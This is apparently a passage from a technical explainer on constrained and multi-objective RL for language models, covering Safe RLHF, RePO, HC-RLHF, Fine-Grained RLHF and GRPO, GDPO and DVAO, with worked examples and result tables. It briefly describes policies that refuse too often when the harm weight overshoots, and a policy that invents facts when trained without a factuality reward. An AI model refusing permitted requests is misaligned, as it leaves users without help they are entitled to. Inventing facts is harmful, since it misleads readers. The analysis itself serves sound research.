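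In the second round of training, λ started at 0.5, α was 0.04 and the limit on the average cost was −3. If the average cost is −1, it exceeds the limit by 2, so $\ln\lambda$ rises by $0.04 \times 0.5 \times 2 = 0.04$ and λ becomes $0.5 \times e^{0.04} \approx 0.52$. Training then puts more weight on reducing harm, even though the average cost is already on the safe side of zero.

*Lagrangian Methods*, a page of OmniSafe's documentation, gives a simpler rule that adds α times the excess directly to λ and replaces any negative result with zero. With the same numbers, λ would rise from 0.5 to 0.58. Under the logarithmic rule, λ can never reach zero, so the cost signal always keeps some weight. But because the change is proportional to λ, λ moves slowly when it is small and quickly when it is large. With a constant excess of 2, λ takes about 225 updates to climb from 0.05 to 0.5, passes 5 after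 only 24 more, and reaches 19 two updates later. In real training the excess should shrink as the policy changes, but the example shows why the launch script caps λ at 5.

According to OmniSafe's documentation, Lagrangian methods are sensitive to the starting value and learning rate of λ. If either is too high, the policy may earn little reward, and if they are too low, it may exceed the cost limit. The documentation also lists overshoot as a problem. λ is updated using the costs of responses the policy has already written, and the policy needs several updates to adjust to a new λ. λ keeps rising during this delay, so by the time the average cost has fallen far enough, λ is too high and the policy may refuse too often until λ comes down again.

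The settings for *Safe RLHF* varied considerably, which suggests that they needed tuning:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Launch script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on average cost | 0 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Starting value of λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Learning rate of λ | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| KL coefficient β | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Weight of the supervised loss | 8 | 2 | 1 | 16 |

The history of λ matters as much as the advantages in explaining a trained policy. A cost advantage of −2.5 for "Sorry" contributes +0.83 to the combined advantage at λ = 0.5 and +2.08 at λ = 5.

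### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

In 2023, Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a small model even then, in three successive rounds. Human annotators judged 53.08% of the model's responses to the test prompts harmful before the first round and 2.45% after the third.

The researchers also had GPT-4 and human judges compare the models in pairs, and converted the results to Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. In the human judgements, the final model gained 363.86 points over the original on helpfulness and 237.98 on harmlessness. By the standard Elo formula, it should beat the original in about 89% of comparisons on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. GPT-4's judgements gave gains of 244.91 on helpfulness and 268.31 on harmlessness.

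The experiment shows that the whole procedure worked on this model and on prompts the researchers had put together themselves. It doesn't show how much each part contributed, because between rounds they trained new reward and cost models, added prompts on which the previous policy had failed, and changed the settings for λ. Each round also started from the previous round's policy and used it as the reference model, so the KL penalty kept the new policy close to that one. A log-ratio from the third round therefore measures only what changed in that round. Measuring the effect of all three rounds requires the original Alpaca-7B as the reference.

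Some responses from the first round look like a compromise between the two objectives. Asked about the ideal murder weapon, the policy opened and closed with a refusal but in between described which weapons would suit which situation. Dai and colleagues describe such responses as an intermediate state on the way to more helpfulness and less harm. By the third round the policy refused without giving the details. A policy trained on one combined score could also produce a mixture of refusal and detail, so the first-round response doesn't show that the refusal came from the cost signal and the details from the reward signal.

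### The comparison with seven fixed weights

To test whether adjusting λ helps, Dai and colleagues also trained policies on the single reward $R - \nu C$, with ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 compared each policy with Alpaca-7B. Low and high weights improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results, but Safe RLHF, which adjusts λ during training, did better on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

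This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the second critic, because *Safe RLHF* also changes the weight during training. The policies with fixed weights learned from one combined reward, so they needed only one critic.

There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that the second critic explains much of the gap. Advantages are additive, so if the critics are accurate, the advantage for the reward $R - \lambda C$ is exactly $A^r - \lambda A^c$. With a fixed λ, two accurate critics give the policy the same update as one. Separate critics can help when λ changes, because a single critic has to relearn its predictions each time. For example, before the first token of a response to the question about the door, a single critic should predict $0.5 - 0.5\lambda$, which is 0 at λ = 1 and 0.25 at λ = 0.5, while separate reward and cost critics can each keep predicting 0.5.

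An adjustable weight has a clearer advantage because a good fixed weight can be hard to choose in advance. In the door example, the policy never refuses if the fixed weight is below 0.6 and always refuses if it is above 0.6. A list of candidate weights that includes 0.5 and 1 but nothing between them would miss the balance, while an adaptive λ can move back and forth around 0.6. The KL penalty makes the transition less abrupt, but choosing a fixed weight can still be hard.

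The KL penalty may also have put the higher fixed weights at a disadvantage. In *Safe RLHF*, multiplying the combined reward by $1+\lambda$ gives $R - \lambda C$ with a KL coefficient of $\tfrac{\beta}{2}(1+\lambda)$, so the penalty grows with λ. The formula for the fixed weights doesn't scale the penalty this way. If those runs also used β = 0.1, their penalty would match that of *Safe RLHF* at a weight of 1 but be about fifty times weaker, relative to the scores, at a weight of 100. The policy with ν = 100 may then have done badly partly because the penalty was too weak to keep it near the reference model.

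Isolating the effect of the second critic would take two more runs, one with two critics and a fixed λ and one with a single critic and an adaptive λ. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses something close to the second design. It trains Pythia-70m (70 million parameters) on scores from reward and cost models released by the *Safe RLHF* group. It adjusts the multiplier, subtracts the weighted cost from the reward and runs a PPO update on the result. The experiment tests whether the algorithm converges and includes no comparison with separate critics. It does show that a developer can solve the constrained problem without separate advantages, so knowing that a policy was trained under a cost limit doesn't tell us whether it had a cost critic.

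### Safe responses that offset unsafe ones

A policy can meet a limit on average cost and still give unsafe responses. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this *safety compensation* and gives an example with two prompts. The response to one has a cost of −10 and the response to the other has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero, although the second response is unsafe. The policy that gives burglary instructions 40% of the time is another example, in which the safe and unsafe responses are to the same prompt.

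Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization or RePO, counts only costs above zero:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y) - \lambda \max(C(x,y),\,0)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

A very safe response can no longer offset an unsafe one. For the question about the door, the refusal is worth −1 whatever the value of λ, and the full answer is worth $2 - 3\lambda$, so the refusal is better when λ is above 1. RePO raises λ, up to a fixed maximum, whenever a batch contains an unsafe response, and never lowers it.

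RePO keeps both critics from *Safe RLHF* but uses the cost model to split each batch into safe and unsafe responses. Safe responses contribute only their reward advantage to the update, while unsafe ones contribute the combination of reward and cost, divided by $1+\lambda$. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models, using the *Safe RLHF* reward and cost models for both training and evaluation. They also used GPT-4 to rate safety on a different mix of prompts.

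| Model and method | Change in average reward | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before training | – | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B, *Safe RLHF* | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before training | – | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama3.2-3B, *Safe RLHF* | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
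| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

The Llama3.2-3B results clearly show safety compensation. After *Safe RLHF*, the average cost was −6.92, far below zero, yet the cost model still classified 23% of the responses as unsafe. RePO reduced that share to about 9% and slightly increased the reward.

Peng and colleagues treat the comparison as a test of counting only positive costs, but RePO also never lowers λ and applies the KL penalty differently. For Alpaca-7B, they used the *Safe RLHF* group's released policy, whereas they trained their own policy directly against the models that later scored it. GPT-4 was not used in that training, so its judgements are better evidence of a real improvement.

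Sorting the batch also changes the effect of the advantages. In the door example, with λ = 1 and refusals at 50%, "Sorry" gets only its reward advantage of −1.5, because a refusal is safe, while "First" gets −0.5. The update pushes the refusal down harder, so the full answer becomes more likely. This reverses only when λ exceeds 3, although refusal scores better under the objective once λ exceeds 1. The thresholds differ because the update leaves out the refusal's negative cost advantage, which reflects that it is safer than the alternative. The experiments suggest that a rising λ overcomes this in practice. Still, the harm signal in RePO suppresses unsafe answers but never directly reinforces refusals, while in *Safe RLHF* it does both.

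Every such limit also depends on the cost model's accuracy. If the model scores a safe response as unsafe because of an alarming word, as in the examples from Pandit and colleagues, RePO would penalise that response.

### Testing the limit on held-out prompts

A policy can meet its limit on the training batches and exceed it on other prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a statistical test for this. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside before training. It trains a policy on the rest under a deliberately strict limit:

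$$\text{average cost} + K \times \text{standard deviation of the cost} \le \tau$$

Here τ is the limit, and $K$ is larger when there is less data or when the developer wants more confidence. After training, the policy answers the held-out prompts, and a t-test gives an upper bound on its true average cost. If the bound is within the limit, the method returns the policy. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution.

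Suppose the limit is zero, the held-out responses have an average cost of −0.3 with a standard deviation of 8, and the developer accepts a 10% risk of error. With 4,000 prompts, the upper bound on the average cost is about $-0.3 + 1.28 \times 8/\sqrt{4000} \approx -0.14$, so the policy passes. With 100 prompts, the bound is about +0.73, so the same policy fails.

Chittepu and colleagues prove that the probability of the method returning a policy over the cost limit is no higher than the chosen level. The proof assumes that the average of the test scores follows a normal distribution, which is a reasonable approximation for large samples. The guarantee covers the average cost, so safe responses can still offset unsafe ones. It also assumes that future users send the same mix of prompts as the test data, and the researchers note that new ways of phrasing harmful requests could weaken it.

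A more basic problem is that they train their cost model only on rankings of harm, without the safe-or-unsafe labels that *Safe RLHF* uses. Nothing in the training therefore places zero at the border between safe and unsafe. The test can certify that the average score is below a threshold without showing that the threshold is related to safety.

In 30 trials with a small model and an accepted risk of 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a policy over the limit. A method that failed 9.5% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 30, so the trials are consistent with the theorem but don't show that the failure rate is much below 10%. The researchers also ran HC-RLHF and *Safe RLHF* once each at limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five limits, while *Safe RLHF* missed −9 and −12. GPT-4 then compared responses from policies trained with the two methods on 100 new prompts.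 It judged HC-RLHF's response less harmful on 46 prompts and *Safe RLHF*'s on 29, and found no difference on 25.

HC-RLHF uses no critic. It samples two responses to each prompt and uses the score of one as the baseline for the other. Each score already combines reward and cost, so there are no separate advantages to log, although a developer can still log the reward and cost separately.

### Replacing the adaptive λ with a fixed penalty

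Pandit and colleagues object to the constant adjustment of λ. They argue that the theory behind Lagrangian training guarantees that the limit holds only on average over the policies produced during training, while developers deploy one policy. Their method, Certifiable Safe RLHF, maximises

$$J_R(\theta) - \lambda \max(J_C(\theta),\, 0)$$

with a fixed λ. The penalty applies only while the average cost exceeds the limit. RePO takes the maximum for each response, whereas this formula takes it after averaging. In the example about the door, any fixed λ above 0.6 leads to the same solution as the original constrained problem, with 60% refusals and 40% burglary instructions. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that they enforce safety on average and argue that a limit on every possible response would make training brittle.

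Their theorem is that if all rewards lie between $-R_{max}$ and $R_{max}$, and λ is at least $R_{max}/\epsilon$, the best policy under the penalty exceeds the limit by at most ε and earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit. The reasoning is that this policy breaks the limit only if the extra reward outweighs the penalty. But the extra reward can be as large as $2R_{max}$, the difference between the highest and lowest rewards, so λ should be at least $2R_{max}/\epsilon$. With rewards between −10 and 10 and a permitted excess of 0.1, λ would have to be at least 200.

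In practice, Pandit and colleagues use a moderate λ and don't calculate $R_{max}$, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover the policies they trained. The guarantee also applies to the best possible policy, which PPO may not find. As the example shows, a moderate λ can be enough, but a developer has to test whether it is. Human judges preferred the final policy's responses in about 60% of comparisons. That policy also used the new cost model, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of the fixed penalty alone.

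A fixed penalty makes the training history simpler to read, because the weight on cost at each step is λ if the policy was over the limit and zero otherwise. The developer still has to record which steps were over the limit.

### Methods that need no critic

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no critics. It trains the policy on pairs of responses, raising the log-ratio of the preferred response relative to that of the other. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, review several ways to add a cost limit. One uses trained reward and cost models to relabel the pairs according to reward minus λ times cost. Another, SafeDPO, swaps the order of a pair when annotators preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. A third, SACPO, requires choosing a good value of λ in advance, which can go wrong. When Peng and colleagues applied SACPO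 to Llama3.2-3B, the reward rose by 2.90 but the average cost stayed at 4.12, well above the limit.

Du and colleagues first train one policy on the helpfulness comparisons alone. They then train a second policy on the harm comparisons, using the first policy's log-ratios in place of a reward model while they adjust λ. This method needs only two trained models, while *Safe RLHF* needs at least three. The first policy also shows what the helpfulness data would have produced without the harm data.

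Calculating separate advantages for reward and cost doesn't require separate critics. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robots with a version of GRPO, calculates one advantage for task reward and another for safety cost, and combines them with a Lagrange multiplier.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) keeps the language model frozen and balances reward against cost while the model generates text. Neither objective changes the weights, so they can't contain a trace of either, and any explanation of a refusal has to come from the reward and cost signals used during generation. The paper also describes RAD, a 2026 successor to HC-RLHF that constrains the whole distribution of costs, not only the average.

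## Adding several rewards before one critic, or after normalising each

*Safe RLHF* keeps reward and cost separate until the policy update, where it subtracts λ times the cost advantage from the reward advantage. A simpler design adds the weighted scores first and trains one critic on the total. With fixed weights and accurate critics, both designs give the policy the same advantages, but the single critic does not estimate each objective's contribution. GRPO has no critic and normalises scores by dividing by their standard deviation, so its update also depends on whether the scores are added before or after normalising.

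### Three reward models and one critic

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, trained a model to answer questions from passages of text. Their annotators didn't only compare whole answers. They also marked the stretches of text that contained an error and named the type of error. Each of three reward models learned one type and scores text at its own length:

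| Reward model | Errors it penalises | Text it scores | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Irrelevance, repetition, incoherence | Each part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | +1 or −1 | 0.3 |
| Factuality | False or unverifiable statements | Each sentence | +1 or −1 | 0.5 |
| Completeness | Missing information | The whole answer | Any number | 0.3 |

The method, Fine-Grained RLHF, combines them into one reward for each token:

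$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3} \sum_{j} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x,y,j) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

$T_j^k$ is the last token of the $j$-th piece of text that reward model $k$ scores, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 at that token and 0 elsewhere. Most tokens therefore get only the KL penalty.

In an example from Wu and colleagues, a user asks whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The model's first sentence says that it takes longer, which the factuality model marks as false. The second correctly explains that water boils at a lower temperature there. Without the KL penalty, the last token of the first sentence gets a reward of 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The last token of the second gets 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.1, where the final 0.3 is the completeness score.

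PPO then trains one critic on these sums. A developer could still tell from a −0.2 in a log that the sentence was relevant but false, because no other combination of the two scores gives that number. The advantages can't be decoded this way, because they add up rewards from later sentences, including a completeness score that can take any value, and subtract a prediction of the total.

Human evaluators compared answers from this policy and from one trained on a single reward model for overall preference on 200 test questions. They found the fine-grained policy's answer more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, with ties in the rest. It also made fewer factual and relevance errors. They preferred its answer overall in 30.5% of cases and the other policy's in 24.5%, a gap small enough to be due to chance in a sample of this size.

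The comparison changes more than the number of reward models. Fine-Grained RLHF also gives feedback in the middle of an answer, which can help even when there is only one objective. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 only to avoid toxic text, and scoring each sentence instead of the whole text reduced the average toxicity score from 0.130 to 0.081. The preference model was also weak, agreeing with annotators on 57.2% of pairs, compared with 70.9% for the completeness model.

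### Retraining without one reward

Changing the weights on the separate rewards shows their effects clearly. Wu and colleagues trained policies with relevance weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 and kept the other two weights fixed. As the relevance weight fell, the average answer length grew from 75 to 99 to 110. The share of sentences without factual errors, as judged by the reward model, rose from 76% to 82% to 86%, while the share of relevant text fell from 64% to 51% to 43%. The relevance model tends to penalise background information, even though this information makes answers more complete and keeps them close to the source passages.

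They also retrained the policy three times, leaving out a different reward model each time. In the table, relevance and factuality are shares of text without errors, completeness is an average score, and higher is better for all three.

| Training | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 | 96.69 |
| All three rewards | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 101.76 |
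| Without relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179.31 |
| Without factuality | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78.08 |
| Without completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 93.92 |

Without the relevance reward, the policy copied long stretches of the passages. Without the factuality reward, it answered directly, ignored the passages and made things up.

A strong reward signal can leave a behaviour almost unchanged if other signals push the opposite way. In the first two rows, relevance moved only from 0.514 to 0.516 during training and length rose by 5%. Someone comparing just the trained policy with its reference model could conclude that the relevance reward had done nothing. The third row shows that without it, relevance would have halved and answers would have become 76% longer.

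The rewards also affected qualities they weren't designed to measure. The factuality reward made answers longer and more complete, probably because copying from the passages is a safe way to avoid false statements. Completeness ended higher than it started even when training included no completeness reward.

Retraining without a signal is the strongest evidence of what that signal did, because it shows directly how the policy turns out when the signal is absent. The retrained policy also reflects the indirect effects of removing the signal, whereas logged advantages cover only the responses the original policy wrote. The method works for any arrangement of critics, and some of its results, such as response length, don't depend on the accuracy of a reward model.

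The individual effects found by removing one reward at a time don't add up to the total change. Judging by the table, relevance shortened answers by about 78, while factuality lengthened them by 24 and completeness by 8. These sum to a decrease of 46, but answers actually grew by 5. Each run measures one signal's effect in the presence of the other two, so the effects can't be treated as shares of the total. Removing a reward while keeping β fixed also makes the KL penalty stronger relative to the remaining rewards. In addition, each signal needs its own full training run.

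### Normalising the total in GRPO

GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses to each prompt and compares them with one another. With several rewards, developers usually add the weighted scores of each response and then normalise the totals:

$$s_i = \sum_k w_k r_{i,k}, \qquad A_i = \frac{s_i - \text{mean}(s_1, \dots, s_G)}{\text{std}(s_1, \dots, s_G)}$$

Every token of response $i$ gets the same advantage $A_i$. If GRPO only subtracted the mean, adding the rewards before or after the subtraction would give the same result, as it does with accurate critics. But GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, so the order matters, because the standard deviation of the summed reward depends on how the rewards vary together.

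NVIDIA's project page *DLER GDPO* illustrates the problem with two responses and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. Suppose the first response earns nothing and the second earns one reward. The totals are 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.7071, so the advantages are −0.7071 and +0.7071. If the second response earns both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.4142, and the advantages are the same as before. Training therefore reinforces a response that satisfies one objective as strongly as one that satisfies both.

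Dividing by the spread can also cancel a developer's chosen weight. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) examines agents given a small bonus for predicting their next observation. If every attempt in a group fails at the main task in the same way, their total rewards have the form $C + w s_i$, where $C$ is a constant and $s_i$ is the bonus before weighting. The weight $w$ then multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the advantage, so a bonus with a weight of 0.01 affects the policy update as much as one with a weight of 1. The paper reports advantages of 5 to 9 in either direction from such a bonus.

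The weights in a configuration file describe how the totals were computed, but an objective with a tiny weight may still have controlled the update on every prompt where the main reward didn't vary.

### Normalising each reward in GDPO

*GDPO* (2026), which NVIDIA released in January 2026 and published at the machine learning conference ICML that year, reverses the order. Group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation normalises each reward within the group and then adds:

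$$A_{i,k} = \frac{r_{i,k} - \text{mean}(r_{1,k}, \dots, r_{G,k})}{\text{std}(r_{1,k}, \dots, r_{G,k})}, \qquad A_i = \sum_k w_k A_{i,k}$$

A reward that is the same for every response contributes zero. Finally, GDPO normalises the sums across the whole batch of prompts. Since the advantages in each group already average zero, this step only changes their scale.

In the two-response example, a response that earns one reward still gets +0.7071, because only one reward varies. A response that earns both gets +0.7071 for each, or +1.4142 in total. The weights are also applied after the division, so the small bonus from the previous example would keep its small weight relative to the advantages on other prompts.

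The first test was tool calling, with one reward for the correct call and another for the required format. Each figure is an average over five training runs:

| Model and method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, before training | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, before training | 31.90% | 58.37% |
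| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

Removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO would also keep totals of 1 and 2 distinct. On the smaller model, that version reached 29.26% accuracy but never learned the format. The correctness reward covers a much wider range than the format reward, so without the division, differences in format may have been too small to have an effect.

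The mathematics test rewarded correct answers and responses of at most 4,000 tokens. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Too long before | Too long, GRPO | Too long, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
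| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Both methods shortened responses at some loss of accuracy, and GDPO lost less. Across these three models and five mathematics benchmarks, GDPO was more accurate in ten of the fifteen comparisons, GRPO was more accurate in four, and they tied in one. GDPO had fewer overlong responses in all fifteen. The paper's claim that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO therefore holds for the length limit but is too strong for accuracy.

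Separate normalisation is useful when one reward only records failures. *SLIC* (2026) trains small models to design analogue circuits, where an invalid design receives a fixed penalty. If most of the spread in a group comes from that penalty, the differences between working designs almost vanish after normalisation. *SLIC* therefore computes one advantage for validity over the whole group and another for performance over only the designs that the simulator could measure, so failed circuits no longer affect how the working ones compare.

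### When the separate advantages cancel

Normalising each reward has a side effect that can appear with as few as three responses. Suppose the first reward is (1, 1, 0) across the three responses and the second is (0, 0, 1), so each response earns exactly one reward.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reward | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second reward | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| First reward, normalised | +0.577 | +0.577 | −1.155 |
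| Second reward, normalised | −0.577 | −0.577 | +1.155 |
| Sum with equal weights | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first reward has a mean of 2/3 and the second a mean of 1/3, and both have a standard deviation of 0.577. Their normalised values are opposites, so with equal weights they sum to zero and this group doesn't update the policy. Rescaling in the batch step leaves the sums at zero. GRPO wouldn't update the policy from this group either, because all three totals are 1. GDPO was meant to preserve distinctions that GRPO loses, but it doesn't preserve any here.

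The same thing happens whenever one reward falls linearly as the other rises. If $r_2 = a - b\,r_1$ with any positive $b$, normalising removes $a$ and $b$, so the normalised $r_2$ is the negative of the normalised $r_1$. Any two conflicting rewards have this relationship in a group that contains just two kinds of response.

The question about the neighbour's door is such a case, and GDPO does worse than GRPO on it. In an example group of two full answers and two refusals, each full answer scores 2 for helpfulness and each refusal scores −1. The reward for harmlessness is the negative of the cost, so each full answer gets −3 and each refusal gets 2.

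| Method | Full answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Two critics with λ = 1 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| GRPO on the total | −0.87 | +0.87 |
| GDPO with equal weights | 0 | 0 |

The first two methods favour the refusal because the harm scores differ by 5 and the helpfulness scores by only 3. Normalisation makes these differences the same size, so GDPO would still favour neither answer if the cost of the full answer were 300 instead of 3. With unequal weights, the objective with the larger weight would win on this prompt, however harmful the answer was. Ignoring the size of a difference loses little when rewards are only 0 or 1, but the loss is serious for a cost model trained to rank degrees of harm.

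NVIDIA's project page works through only the two-response example and doesn't discuss cancellation. The lay summary published with the ICML version of *GDPO* illustrates GRPO's fault with one response that is accurate but verbose and another that is brief but wrong. In a group of just these two, the accuracy rewards are (1, 0) and the brevity rewards are (0, 1), so GDPO with equal weights gives both an advantage of zero, as GRPO does.

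A developer who logs only the combined advantages would find nothing for these prompts and might conclude that the prompts had no influence on training. The separate advantages would show that the two objectives conflict strongly. Both versions of the code on NVIDIA's page start with a table of separate scores for each response, so a developer can save those scores with either method.

One remedy is to make an easy reward conditional on a harder one. In one version of the mathematics experiments, a response earns the length reward only if it is also correct. A brief wrong answer then earns nothing, so the accuracy rewards are still (1, 0) but the brevity rewards become (0, 0), and training pushes the policy towards the accurate response. With this change, GDPO's accuracy on AIME for DeepSeek-R1-7B rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and its share of overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. GRPO's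 accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, but 29.2% of its responses were then too long. Changing the weights was less effective, and lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 barely changed the number of overlong responses.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from post-training, recommends the same approach after four failed attempts with separately normalised rewards. None of them beat a baseline with a single reward in which the secondary objectives counted only when the answer was correct. According to the logs, the plain version, which had five rewards, failed because the correctness signal was diluted. One of the other attempts ran out of memory and another was unstable, so the results are more evidence of practical difficulty than a clean comparison of methods.

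Making the length reward conditional on correctness makes the policy harder to explain later, because the length advantage no longer measures length alone. A response can get a lower length advantage for being wrong, so a log with a separate column for each of the two objectives would make them look more separate than they were.

### What separate normalisation can distinguish

Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, give a proof of what the order of operations preserves. They hold all the other responses in a group fixed and vary the rewards of one. Under GRPO, its advantage depends only on its weighted total, so any two sets of rewards with the same total produce the same update. Under separate normalisation, the advantage is

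$$A_1 = \sum_k w_k f_k(r_{1,k}),$$

where each function $f_k$ depends on how the other responses scored on reward $k$. Shifting some reward from one objective to another changes two different functions, and the changes are "generically nonzero": they fail to cancel except in special cases.

For example, of four responses to a mathematics problem, two might be correct but long, one correct and short, and one short but wrong.

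| | Correct, long (two) | Correct, brief | Wrong, brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| GRPO advantage | −0.50 | +1.50 | −0.50 |
| GDPO advantage | −0.37 | +1.37 | −0.63 |

GRPO treats the long correct responses and the wrong one alike. GDPO suppresses the wrong one more, because errors are rare in this group, where three of the four responses are correct. If errors were common and most responses were short, GDPO would suppress the long response more. The difference depends on how rare each failure is within the group, not on which failure matters more to a user.

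The three-response example is one of the special cases that the proof excludes. If the first response earned the second reward instead of the first, the two rewards would still be exact opposites and its advantage would still be zero. Such an exact coincidence is unlikely with continuous rewards, but with rewards of 0 or 1 its likelihood depends on the group size and how much the objectives conflict. If the two rewards were independent and each had a 50% chance, they would cancel completely in about 9% of groups of three, but in only about one in 65,000 groups of 16. If every response satisfies exactly one of the two objectives, the rewards cancel completely whatever the group size.

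Ye and colleagues applied separate normalisation to image captioning, rewarding precision (correct statements), recall (coverage of a reference caption) and language quality. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model and then removed one component at a time. DCScore measures correctness and completeness, CaptionQA measures how well someone could answer questions from the caption, and CapArena compares captions in pairs.

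| Training | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Caption length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| Full method | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |
| Rewards added before normalising | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 | 96 |
| Without precision | 41.2 | 73.6 | −13.8 | 163 |
| Without recall | 51.8 | 74.9 | −19.3 | 152 |
| Without language quality | 53.4 | 76.3 | −51.0 | 375 |

Adding the rewards first made the policy worse than the untrained model on all three benchmarks, a much larger effect than in NVIDIA's experiments.

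The other rows extend what Wu and colleagues found with a critic. Retraining without the recall reward hardly changed DCScore or CaptionQA, although recall had the same weight as the other two rewards and normalisation had brought its advantages to the same scale. A log of advantages would not reveal how little recall affected these two scores, because it would show a steady contribution from recall.

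Removing the language reward nearly doubled caption length, but this doesn't isolate the effect of language quality. Ye and colleagues set the language reward to zero whenever a caption was less than half or more than twice as long as the reference. Removing the reward therefore also removed the length limit, and an ablation can't separate signals that the developer combined into one reward.

### Weights that change with the spread

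GDPO gives every reward the same spread in each group, including rewards that hardly vary. Two methods from 2026 adjust the weights during training to correct for this. Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, give more weight to rewards with a larger standard deviation $\sigma_k$ within the group:

$$\tilde w_k = \frac{w_k \sigma_k}{\sum_l w_l \sigma_l}, \qquad A_i^{\text{DVAO}} = \sum_k \tilde w_k A_{i,k}$$

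Each separate advantage $A_{i,k}$ already has $\sigma_k$ in its denominator. The new weight has $\sigma_k$ in its numerator, so the two cancel:

$$A_i^{\text{DVAO}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k \big(r_{i,k} - \text{mean}(r_k)\big)}{\sum_l w_l \sigma_l} = \frac{s_i - \text{mean}(s)}{\sum_l w_l \sigma_l}$$

DVAO's advantage has the same numerator as GRPO's, so DVAO also ranks responses by total reward and gives equal advantages to responses with equal totals. It also has the same fault in the two-response example, where both pairs of totals give advantages of −0.7071 and +0.7071.

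DVAO and GRPO differ in the size of the step. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total, which is small when the objectives conflict and their differences offset each other. DVAO divides by the weighted sum of the separate standard deviations, which is never smaller than the standard deviation of the weighted total, so, as Jiang and colleagues prove, its advantages are never larger than GRPO's. For the question about the door, the refusal gets an advantage of +0.22 under DVAO, +0.87 under GRPO and 0 under GDPO. DVAO still reflects that the harm scores differ by more than the helpfulness scores, but it takes a small step because the objectives disagree.

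Jiang and colleagues compared average accuracy on mathematics, with a length limit as the second objective, and on tool use, with format as the second objective:

| Method | Maths, 4B | Maths, 8B | Tools, 3B | Tools, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.8% | 33.3% | 36.1% | 47.8% |
| GRPO on the total | 39.0% | 46.3% | 51.0% | 58.4% |
| Separate normalisation, no batch step | 38.8% | 45.4% | 53.5% | 44.3% |
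| GDPO | 13.4% | 14.7% | 52.7% | 60.1% |
| DVAO | 42.2% | 47.5% | 56.7% | 63.0% |

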